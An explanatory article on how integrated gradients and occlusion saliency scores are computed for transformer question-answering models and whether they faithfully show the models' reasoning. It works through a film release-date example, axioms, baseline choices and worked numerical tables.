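# Do Integrated Gradients and Occlusion Scores Show How a Transformer Reasons When It Answers Questions?

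## Question answering, saliency scores and the meaning of faithfulness

A saliency method explains a neural network's output by scoring each part of the input by its importance to that output. In a language model, the parts are words or pieces of words. Two common saliency methods are integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from an empty input to the real one, and occlusion, which removes or replaces a word and measures how much the output changes. Researchers usually display the scores as a heat map with the important words shaded. The shading may show only which words the output is sensitive to, although it is easy to read as an account of how the model reasoned.

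Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, studied the difference with questions such as "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask of Fu Manchu?" The model receives the question with a short passage. According to the passage, *Blind Shaft* is a 2003 film about con artists in the coal mines of northern China, and *The Mask of Fu Manchu* is a 1932 pre-Code adventure film, so the right answer is *The Mask of Fu Manchu*.

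### From text to answer

The models discussed here are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Before a transformer can process the question, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google model of the same name with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Rare words are split into several tokens, so Brabin, the surname of the Fu Manchu film's director, becomes "bra" and "bin".

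Each token then gets an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. BERT forms this list by adding three learned lists, one for the token itself, one for its position and one for whether it belongs to the question or the passage. The list has 768 entries in the smaller of the two versions that Devlin and colleagues mainly tested.

The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 12 in that version of BERT and 24 in the larger one. Within a layer, an attention block gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's list separately. Both blocks add their results to the list that was already there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set this out as a running sum. If $x_i^{l}$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $l$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

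$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention}_i^{l} + \text{feedforward}_i^{l}.$$

After a few layers, the list at "1932" can therefore contain information about the film title that precedes it, and the list at "earlier" can contain information about both films. The architecture has no dedicated part for storing dates or comparing them, so any comparison the model makes happens somewhere in these sums.

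How the final lists become an answer depends on the kind of model. In extractive question answering the answer is a stretch of text copied from the passage, so the model only has to locate its two ends. Devlin and colleagues add a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$ to BERT and learn both in training. With $T_i$ for the final list of token $i$, the probability that the answer starts there is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}.$$

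This fraction, the softmax, turns any set of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The end of the answer has a matching formula. A candidate answer from token $i$ to token $j$ has the score $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the model outputs the highest-scoring candidate whose end does not come before its start. For the film question, a correct model selects "The Mask of Fu Manchu" from the passage.

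A generative model, such as those used in today's chatbots, usually generates its answer one token at a time. In the standard design, each token can use information only from the tokens before it, whereas BERT uses context from both directions. The model multiplies the final list at the last position by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The model selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats, so it generates the film's title over several steps, each with its own probabilities.

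A saliency method explains a single number, called the target score. For BERT, this can be the start score of the answer's first token, and for a generative model, it can be the logit or probability of one next token. If a generative model begins its answer with "The", the logit of "The" reflects both the choice of film and the fact that English answers often begin with an article. To address this, Ferrando and colleagues describe a method that explains the difference between two logits, here "The" minus "Blind". The saliency scores then concern why the model named one film and not the other.

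### Gradients and saliency scores

A gradient is a list of rates of change. The gradient for one entry in the embedding of "1932" is the change in the target score divided by a very small change in that entry, with everything else held fixed. If the gradient is 3, raising the entry by 0.01 raises the target score by about 0.03. The smaller BERT has 768 such rates for every token. They describe the model only very close to the actual input, because the rates can change as the embedding changes.

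Saliency methods give each input token a single score. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the scores for an input of $n$ tokens as $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the estimated importance of token $i$ to the model's prediction. One simple method uses the length of the token's gradient vector, which is never negative. Another uses the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding, which can be positive or negative. Perturbation methods, such as occlusion, compute the target score with and without the token and use the difference as the saliency score.

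Gradient and occlusion methods measure different things. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that a gradient measures sensitivity to an infinitesimal change, while someone reading a heat map typically wants to know what would happen if the word were removed, which is a large change. The difference hardly matters when the target score is roughly linear in the embedding, but it can matter a great deal otherwise.

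### Expected steps and shortcuts

What would it mean to answer the film question by reasoning? Ray Choudhury and colleagues set out the steps they would expect from a careful human reader:

1. Interpret the question. "Came out" refers to a release date, there are two films, and "earlier" calls for the smaller of two values.
2. Find the two dates. This requires matching each title in the question to the same title in the passage, and then tying 2003 to *Blind Shaft* and 1932 to *The Mask of Fu Manchu*.
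3. Compare them. Since min(1932, 2003) = 1932, the answer is the film that goes with 1932.

A model can reach the same answer without comparing the two dates. The crudest shortcut is to name whichever film comes second, which gives the right answer here but uses neither date. A subtler shortcut uses the word "pre-Code", a label for Hollywood films made before the industry began to enforce its censorship code in 1934. A model that had learned to connect "pre-Code" with old films could choose correctly even without the years in the passage. Or the model might classify 1932 as an old date without using 2003.

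Models do take shortcuts of this kind on comparison questions. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. The models often gave answers that contradicted their own figures. Name order was the strongest surface cue. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. For the smallest models, a simple statistical predictor based on surface cues (name order, popularity and word associations) predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. The largest models relied more on their numbers, especially when those were accurate. These results make a shortcut plausible on the film question, but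 they don't show that any particular model takes one, since the models in the study had to recall the figures from memory, whereas the film passage gives both dates.

Testing each step separately seems the obvious way to check a model's reasoning. Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?*, did this for questions about dates of birth and death. They asked two systems for the individual dates, for the comparison or subtraction, and for the answer to the original question with its wording reversed ("born first" became "born later"). After training on their data, NumNet+ scored 81.6 out of 100 on questions such as who lived longer, but only 36 when asked how old a person was at death. It did well at subtracting years alone, so it may have compared lifespans without using full dates.

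A correct final answer, then, does not guarantee that a model can perform each step on request. A model may also fail a sub-question because of its wording, even if it can perform the step. The other system, HGN, got 53% of yes-or-no date comparisons right before training on such questions and 100% afterwards, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the form of the questions had been new to it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

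Suppose the model always names the second film. A heat map for the film question that shades "earlier", "2003" and "1932" would then misrepresent what the model did, though most people would find it convincing. A more accurate map might shade the word "or", which would look like nonsense to a reader.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, defined this distinction in the way that much later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and not need the explanation. For the same reason, they reject tests that reward agreement with human-marked words, which reflect what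 the model *should* have used.

A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights and discounting the silly ones, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

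Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a record of the true reasoning process to compare an explanation with. Sun observes that researchers therefore use proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on a few assumptions, which they describe without endorsing. For example, researchers who test heat maps assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. A date comparison fits the independence assumption badly, since 1932 is the earlier date only in relation to 2003. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to lose some information, because it approximates a more complicated process. They would assess faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, instead of judging an explanation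 simply faithful or not.

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs on models designed to be interpretable, offer a stricter definition. Under it, nobody can call a set of scores faithful without first naming the model, a family of interventions (such as replacing one token with a mask) and a tolerance. The scores are then faithful if they meet two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the observed effects of those interventions to within the tolerance.
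- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the altered inputs, so that its response to them is more than a guess about unfamiliar material.

Suppose the token "1932" has a score of 2.0, a prediction that masking it will lower the answer's logit by 2.0. When the token is masked, the logit falls by 1.7. The score is off by 0.3, so it passes on agreement if the tolerance is 0.5 but fails if the tolerance is 0.1. If the model was never trained on masked text, the score fails on validity however close the two numbers are.

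Defining faithfulness this way is more precise, because two researchers can run the same check and get the same result, but it also covers less. Scores can predict the effect of masking each token on its own without showing whether the model compared two dates or spotted the word "pre-Code". Jacovi and Goldberg's definition covers that distinction, but gives no direct way to determine which one happened.

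### Three claims a score might support

Much of the disagreement over saliency scores comes from treating quite different claims as one. Suppose that "1932" gets a high score.

The most modest claim is that the token influenced this output. If changing only that token in this input changes the target score, that is evidence for the claim.

A stronger claim is that the model's answer would change under a realistic edit, for example if the question asked which film came out later, or if the passage dated *Blind Shaft* to 1925. Supporting this claim would require a record of using the scores to correctly predict the model's answers to well-formed edited questions and passages.

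The strongest claim is that the model carried out a particular internal step, in this case comparing two dates. Evidence for this would come from changing the model's internal representation of one date, without changing the text, and finding that the answer changes as it would if the model were comparing the dates.

The modest claim can be true when the stronger one is false. A model might treat any year beginning with "19" as old and name the film next to it. The token "1932" influences its output, so the modest claim is true. But if we change 2003 to 1925, the correct answer becomes *Blind Shaft*, and the model has two "old" films and no way to choose between them. A model can also handle one kind of edit without comparing dates. If it names the pre-Code film for "earlier" and the other film for "later", it will answer both versions of the question correctly.

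El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, give an example of evidence about an internal step. They asked models questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and used a form of regression to find a direction in the models' internal lists of numbers that tracked a person's birth year. They then shifted the list for the second person along that direction, without changing the text, and counted how often the answer flipped. For birth and death years in Llama 3 8B, this flipped clearly more answers than a shift in a random direction. The effect appeared only in about the first half of the layers, and the difference was smaller for questions about the latitude of cities, which the model answered barely better than chance. This is good evidence that information about the year affects the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model compares the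 two years, because the count includes every flipped answer, even if the shifted year would not imply the new answer.

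## How integrated gradients is computed for a language model

The gradient of a target score can be zero for an input that clearly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable,

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. The function rises steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. Suppose the real input is $x = 2$ and the baseline, the value that stands for absent information, is $x = 0$. The output is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, and since $x$ is the only variable, it must account for the whole difference. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is 0 and $x$ gets no credit.

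Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients (IG), which averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. Here the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the path's length, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

Language models have flat regions too. When a model gives its answer a probability close to 1, small changes to the text barely change that probability. Its gradients are then tiny for every token, including the tokens that made the probability high.

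### The formula and a worked example

Let $F$ be the target score, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline, where $x$ and $x'$ are lists of $n$ numbers. IG moves along the straight line $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. If $g_i(\alpha)$ is the gradient of $F$ for entry $i$ at the point that $\alpha$ marks on this line, the score of entry $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

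The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that entry $i$ moves. In practice, a program takes $m$ evenly spaced points and adds up the gradients there:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each point takes one forward run of the model and one backward pass, which yields the gradients for all the entries at once.

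The scores have a property called completeness: they add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. To see why, consider a very small step along the line. Each entry moves a little, and the change in $F$ is the sum, over all entries, of the movement times the gradient. IG keeps a running total of each entry's part. At the end of the line, the totals together must equal the whole change in $F$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, write the proof in one line, using the fundamental theorem of line integrals:

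$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla F(x' + \alpha(x - x')) \cdot (x - x')\, d\alpha = F(x) - F(x').$$

For a worked example, take a model with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if it is absent. The target score is

$$F(a, b) = \sigma(4a + 2b - 1), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

With the baseline at $(0, 0)$ and the input at $(1, 1)$, the output rises from $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$ to $\sigma(5) = 0.993$, so the IG attributions sum to 0.724. The gradient for $a$ is twice the gradient for $b$ at every point on the line, so $a$ gets two thirds of the total and $b$ gets one third.

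| Calculation | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 0.483 | 0.241 | 0.724 |
| Four steps, gradient at the end of each | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.563 |
| Four steps, gradient at the middle of each | 0.490 | 0.245 | 0.734 |
| Gradient at the input only | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.040 |

The gradient at the input ranks the two words correctly but accounts for less than 6% of the change, because the curve has almost flattened out by then. With a baseline of zero, multiplying this gradient by the input is the same as running IG with a single step, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out. With four steps and the gradient taken at the end of each, the total is still 22% too low, because the curve is steepest near the baseline and the first step ends past the steepest part. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step requires the same amount of computation and gives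 a total only about 1% too high. With gradients at the ends, 20 steps bring the total to within about 4% of the change.

### Why a straight line

Completeness holds for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, but different paths can give very different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. On the straight line, $x_1$ is always smaller, so it gets the entire score of 1. If $x_1$ moves first and $x_2$ second, the minimum rises only while $x_2$ is moving, so $x_2$ gets the entire score. Averaging over both orders, a method known as the Shapley value, gives each variable 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

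For the film question, a program could take the two years as plain numbers and return $\min(1932, 2003)$. It would compare the years, but IG with both baselines at zero would give the whole score to 1932 and none to 2003.

To justify the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues set out axioms, properties that they think any attribution method should have. Besides completeness, they are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one variable and the outputs differ, that variable gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this on the flat function. A companion axiom gives a score of zero to any variable that the function ignores.
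- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if they compute it by different steps.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two variables never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

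They argued that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the companion axiom, and that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry. The argument had gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the claim about path methods to an economics theorem about sharing the cost of a project, where extra demand never lowers the cost. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, so the theorem does not carry over, and paths that double back on themselves satisfy the same axioms. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no score is negative if the function never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. They also report that other researchers had found single paths besides the straight line that satisfy all the original axioms.

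Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved several corrected versions. In one of them, IG is the only method that uses a single path that never doubles back, preserves symmetry and gives the same scores when the units of an input change. These conditions single out the straight line, but they require more assumptions than the original paper stated. None of the corrected versions concerns language, where most points on the line are not valid inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues also say that their method does not address interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

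### Four choices for text

*The target score.* Because IG is linear in the function it explains, the scores for a difference between two logits, such as "The" minus "Blind", are the scores for the first minus the scores for the second. Explaining a probability gives different scores from explaining a logit. In the worked example, explaining $4a + 2b - 1$ instead of its sigmoid would give scores of exactly 4 and 2 with a single step, because its gradient is constant.

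Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no information and has a target score near zero. For images they use a black image. For text they use all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledge that a text of zero embeddings is not a valid input. They used this baseline on a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for. "How many" scored highly for numeric answers, as expected, but the name "charles" scored highly for yes-or-no answers, which revealed an accidental association in the network.

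Other researchers use the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short inputs, or of the mask token, which replaced hidden words during BERT's training. Enguehard (2023) argues for the mask in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*. Training teaches the model to treat a mask as a missing word, but it never adjusts the padding embedding, which could happen to lie close to a real word's embedding. In Enguehard's tests on sentiment classifiers, IG did much better with the mask than with padding. Most chatbots have no mask token, and Madsen and colleagues point out that standard next-token training never teaches a model to treat a zero or padding embedding as missing information.

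Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of $F(x) - F(x')$. They advise checking the sum each time and adding steps if it is off. For a translation network with a more sharply curving output, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Extra steps may not change the explanation much. On a BERT sentiment classifier, Enguehard found that going from 50 to 250 steps cut the average gap between the sum and $F(x) - F(x')$ from 0.304 to 0.055, but the scores were barely better at identifying influential words. A small gap means that the sum is close to the integral, but it doesn't show that the baseline is a good choice, because completeness holds for every baseline.

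IG scores every entry of every embedding, so in the smaller BERT the token "1932" gets 768 scores. To get one score per token, researchers usually add these up, as Sanyal and Ren (2021) describe in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) instead take the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares.

Suppose an input had only two tokens and each embedding had only two entries. IG gives "1932" the scores 0.4 and 0.3, and "2003" the scores 0.6 and −0.8. The signed sums are 0.7 and −0.2, which add up to the change in the target score, 0.5, as completeness requires. The negative sum also shows that "2003" lowered the target score. The L2 norms are 0.5 and 1.0, which add up to 1.5 instead of 0.5. They don't show that "2003" lowered the score, and they make it look twice as important as "1932", which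 reverses the ranking. Large scores of opposite sign can cancel in a signed sum, leaving a token near zero even though the model is very sensitive to parts of its embedding, but only the signed sum divides the change in the output among the tokens.

### Blended words and arbitrary baselines

The point halfway between the mask embedding and the embedding of "1932" is a list of 768 numbers that doesn't correspond to any word. IG moves all the tokens together, so at the halfway point the whole passage consists of such blends. The model was never trained on inputs like this, so nothing in its training determines how it should respond to them, but IG still gives their gradients full weight in the average.

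Liu and colleagues found a clear case of this in LLaMA-3.2, a generative model from Meta. They used a zero baseline and 20 steps to explain why the model predicted the word "liberal" for a person described in the prompt. The plain gradient highlighted "Columbia", but IG gave most of its weight to the first few tokens. The only reason to prefer "Columbia" is that it seems more plausible, so they also plotted the gradients along the path. Near the baseline, where the input was almost all zeros, the gradients were large enough to dominate the integral, and they fell off roughly exponentially from the first token onwards. Liu and colleagues attributed this pattern to the "attention sink", the tendency of such models to attend heavily to the first tokens whatever they are. The L2 norm may have made the problem worse, because it prevents large gradients of opposite sign from cancelling.

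Errors are likely near zero because transformers repeatedly rescale each token's list of numbers to a standard size, an operation called layer normalisation. Multiplying a list by 0.1 or 0.5 beforehand makes almost no difference to the result, so on a straight line from zero, nearly all the change happens at the very start. *LibraGrad* (2024) proves that for this operation alone, IG with a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps approaches zero as the small constant that prevents division by zero shrinks, so the sum misses nearly all of the change. The effect is less extreme in a full transformer because it also carries the lists forward without normalising them, but the proof is a good reason to check completeness when the baseline is zero.

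The choice of baseline also changes what the scores measure. If the baseline in the worked example is $(0, 1)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, with the same model and input, the score of $a$ falls from 0.483 to 0.262, and $b$ scores exactly 0 because its value is the same in the baseline and the input. Similarly, if the baseline for the film question keeps the question and blanks only the passage, every word of the question scores 0, including "earlier".

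The choice of baseline also matters when IG is applied inside a layer. *LIG* (2026) compares a zero baseline with one that sets every position to the vector of the token under study. With the second baseline, the token's contribution to itself is zero by construction, so the method has to estimate it from the zero-baseline result. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that attribution scores are meaningful only relative to choices like these and propose a checklist for reporting those choices.

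### Repairs to the path

Sanyal and Ren tried to keep the path close to real words. Their method, discretized IG, starts at the input word and picks a similar word from the vocabulary as an anchor. It then adjusts any entry of the anchor's embedding that falls outside the range between the corresponding entries for the input word and the baseline. The adjusted embedding becomes a point on the path, and the method searches for the next anchor from the current one. On one sentiment classifier, the average distance from the path to the nearest real word fell from 0.344 to 0.229.

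Moving all the words at once can also change the meaning of the sentence, so Enguehard's Sequential IG moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the text intact.

Both papers tested their methods by removing or masking the top-scoring 20% of words and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class fell, with a larger fall counting as better. The table gives the average fall for BERT on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The rows come from separate experiments with different baselines, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

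| Experiment | Baseline | IG | Discretized IG | Sequential IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and Ren | Padding | 0.237 | 0.292 | not tested |
| Enguehard | Mask | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |

Discretized IG beat ordinary IG with a padding baseline, but on this measure it lost to ordinary IG with a mask baseline in all nine of Enguehard's combinations of model and dataset. That casts doubt on the idea that a path is good because it stays close to real words. Some of Sanyal and Ren's own results also cast doubt on it. On a set of longer film reviews, anchors chosen at random from the entire vocabulary improved another measure of the same kind by about 90% as much as their best search did.

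Sequential IG beat ordinary IG in seven of the nine combinations. It multiplies the running time by the number of words in the text, but with 10 steps it still did better than ordinary IG with 250, which takes about the same amount of computation for a 25-word sentence. Its scores also don't satisfy completeness for the input as a whole. In the worked example, $a$ gets 0.262 when only $a$ is moved, and $b$ gets 0.041 when only $b$ is moved. These add up to 0.303, less than half of the 0.724 change that the two words produce together.

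For each word, the sequential IG scores add up to the model's output for the full text minus its output with that word masked. Occlusion with a mask computes exactly the same difference from two runs of the model, without gradients. Enguehard then divides all the scores by a common factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. When sequential IG is reduced to one number per word, it is therefore a slow way to compute occlusion, which makes its good results on tests that mask words less surprising.

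Later variants change other parts of the calculation. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) combines a new curved path with a mask baseline. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, reports that this method performs better than ordinary IG on sentiment and question answering. Expected gradients averages results over baselines taken from the training data, so it doesn't rely on a single artificial baseline. According to *Matryoshka attribution*, expected gradients needs only one backward pass per example.

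*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) explains that unequal weights along the path generally break completeness, which is a drawback of giving less weight to the part where the model behaves strangely. If we drop the first quarter of the path in the worked example, the scores total 0.371 instead of 0.724, because much of the real change happens there. Without further evidence, we can't tell whether a steep stretch near the baseline is an artefact or the point at which the model starts to recognise its input.

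### Scores for generated text

For generated text, IG needs a separate target score for each output token. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a translation network. When it translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, IG attributed the probability of "morgen" mostly to "morning" and the probability of "und" mostly to "and".

In a chatbot, the input for each new token includes the answer so far. The result is a table with a row for each generated token and a column for each earlier token, whether from the user or the model. Bau Lab recommends the software library Inseq, which does this calculation token by token. An answer of 200 tokens, at 50 steps per token, takes 10,000 backward passes.

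The rows also concern different decisions. Once the model has written "The Mask of Fu", the next token hardly depends on the dates, and its score may go mostly to "Fu" and to the title in the passage. The row that matters for the comparison is the one for the token that determines which film the model names, here the first token of the title, and averaging all the rows would obscure its scores.

Averaging is still common for long outputs. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) turns the table into scores between sentences by averaging the scores for every pair of tokens across the two sentences. This makes a long answer readable, but a sentence with one decisive date and 30 unimportant words can get a low score.

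Diffusion language models start from a row of masks and fill in the text over several rounds, so their training gives the mask a meaning that it lacks in ordinary chatbots. Madsen and colleagues use the mask as the IG baseline for their model Steerling-8B. Training includes masks and whole words but not blends of the two, so Madsen and colleagues are only partly right to describe the path from mask to word as one that the model has been trained on.

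*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes separate scores for each round. The method runs the model once with the real prompt and once with the prompt masked, keeping the text generated so far fixed. It then applies IG along the line between the two sets of internal activations at a chosen layer. The scores can show that part of the prompt matters early in generation but not later. However, they are scores for positions inside the network, and by the middle layers these positions no longer stand for single words.

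## How occlusion is computed for a language model

Occlusion scores a token by running the model with and without it. If $F$ is the target score, $x$ the full input and $x_{\setminus i}$ the input with token $i$ removed or replaced, the token's occlusion score is

$$s_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Suppose the model gives *The Mask of Fu Manchu* a probability of 0.90, and masking "1932" lowers it to 0.60. The token's score is the drop, 0.30. If the probability rose, the score would be negative. The program then restores the token and masks the next one, so a text of $n$ tokens takes $n + 1$ forward passes, including one on the unmasked text. Papers on longer texts usually call the method leave-one-out.

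Occlusion uses only the model's outputs, so it satisfies implementation invariance, as IG does. It can't distinguish a program that compares the two years from one that looks up the same answers in a stored table.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used occlusion to check whether an image classifier recognised the object in a picture or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in one internal layer was the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

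Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied occlusion to language. They erased words from film-review sentences and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. When a model is confident in the correct label, the log-likelihood is close to zero, and dividing by it can produce very large scores. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in their most accurate model and 3.3 in their simplest. They used negative scores to find the causes of errors. For example, the model did better on "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" without "bonehead".

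### Why the scores need not add up

In the worked example for IG, the target score was $\sigma(4a + 2b - 1)$ with both words present. Removing a word changes that word's variable from 1 to 0.

| Words present | Target score |
|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.9933 |
| $b$ only | 0.7311 |
| $a$ only | 0.9526 |
| Neither | 0.2689 |

The occlusion score of $a$ is 0.9933 − 0.7311 = 0.262, and the score of $b$ is 0.9933 − 0.9526 = 0.041, the same as with sequential IG. The two scores add up to 0.303, but removing both words lowers the output by 0.724.

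Each score is measured from the full input, where the sigmoid is almost flat and one word is enough to keep the output fairly high. Removing the second word lowers the output much more than removing the first. Once $a$ is gone, removing $b$ lowers the output by another 0.462, and once $b$ is gone, removing $a$ lowers it by another 0.684. In either order, the two drops add up to 0.724, but occlusion measures only the first drop in each order. The sum of the scores can also be too large if words affect the output only in combination.

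Occlusion scores are therefore not shares of the output, though they do sum to the full change in the target score when each word contributes to it separately. If the target is the logit, $4a + 2b - 1$, the scores are 4 and 2, as with IG, and their sum, 6, is the full drop from 5 to −1 when both words are occluded.

In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) don't regard it as a defect that occlusion scores don't add up. They cite an argument that forcing scores to do so can misrepresent a model whose inputs interact. They instead propose that a token's scores across all possible answers should sum to zero. Occlusion meets this requirement whenever the model's scores for the answers are probabilities, because a token that raises the probability of one answer must lower the combined probability of the others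 by the same amount.

### What to measure and how much to remove

Switching from probability to logit changed the ratio between the two scores from about 6:1 to exactly 2:1. It could not change their order, because in that example the probability always rises with the logit. With several possible answers, the order can change. For example, a token that raises every answer's logit by the same amount has a positive score when measured by logit but a score of zero when measured by probability.

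For a generated answer, the usual target is the log-probability of the model's original text. The program keeps this text fixed and computes its probability given the altered prompt. Total log-probability tends to change more for longer answers, so *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which scores the steps in an AI agent's record of its work, divides by the number of tokens in the target text. As with IG, this average includes tokens that merely complete the chosen title. A lower log-probability also doesn't establish that the model would have chosen the other film.

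The occluded unit can be a token, a phrase, a sentence or a whole document. Single tokens give the most detail, but deleting one can leave a different word, as when "bin" is deleted from "Brabin". Removing the whole sentence about *Blind Shaft* avoids this problem and takes only one run, but the resulting score combines the effect of the date with that of the rest of the sentence.

### What to put in the gap

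The formula does not specify $x_{\setminus i}$. Researchers use at least five replacements, shown here for "1932" in "The Mask of Fu Manchu is a 1932 pre-Code adventure film".

| Replacement | What the model receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "… is a pre-Code adventure film" | Later tokens move, and the text may become ungrammatical |
| Mask token | A mask in place of the year | Most chatbots have no mask token |
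| Zero vector | A list of zeros in place of the year's embedding | Ordinary training gives such a list no meaning |
| Blocked attention | The year, hidden from all other tokens | Some newer kinds of layer have no attention weights to block |
| Likely word | "… is a 1933 pre-Code adventure film" | The new word carries information of its own |

Deleting a token also shifts the position of every token after it. BERT's embeddings depend partly on position, so the embeddings of all later tokens change. Many newer models represent the distance between tokens instead, and in these models a deletion brings the words on either side of the gap closer together. The score for "1932" therefore includes the effect of these shifts. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), to keep the length or the tokenization stable, many programs replace tokens instead of deleting them.

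For BERT, the mask token is the obvious replacement. Most chatbots are decoder-only models, in which each token can use only earlier ones, and they have no mask token. Padding and zero vectors have the same weakness here that they have as IG baselines, so researchers must choose between deleting the token, hiding it inside the network and finding a substitute.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, hide tokens by reducing how much other tokens can attend to them, which leaves every position unchanged. They note that there is no consensus on how to implement this. *Jevidence* (2026) reports that blocking attention fails on Qwen models with linear-attention layers, because these layers have no attention weights to block and the hidden token still influences the output.

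Hiding or zeroing a token removes its content and also changes how the model uses the remaining tokens, because the model recomputes its attention. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, separate these two effects in tests that set embeddings to zero. In one version the model recomputes its attention. In the other they keep the attention weights at their original values, so the output changes mainly because the token's content is missing. The same distinction applies to occlusion scores.

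Harbecke and Alt prefer substitutes that fit the sentence. They mask the word, let a language model propose replacements $\hat{x}_i$, and average the classifier's output over them:

$$F(x_{\setminus i}) \approx \sum_{\hat{x}_i} p_{\text{LM}}(\hat{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\, F(x_{\setminus i}, \hat{x}_i).$$

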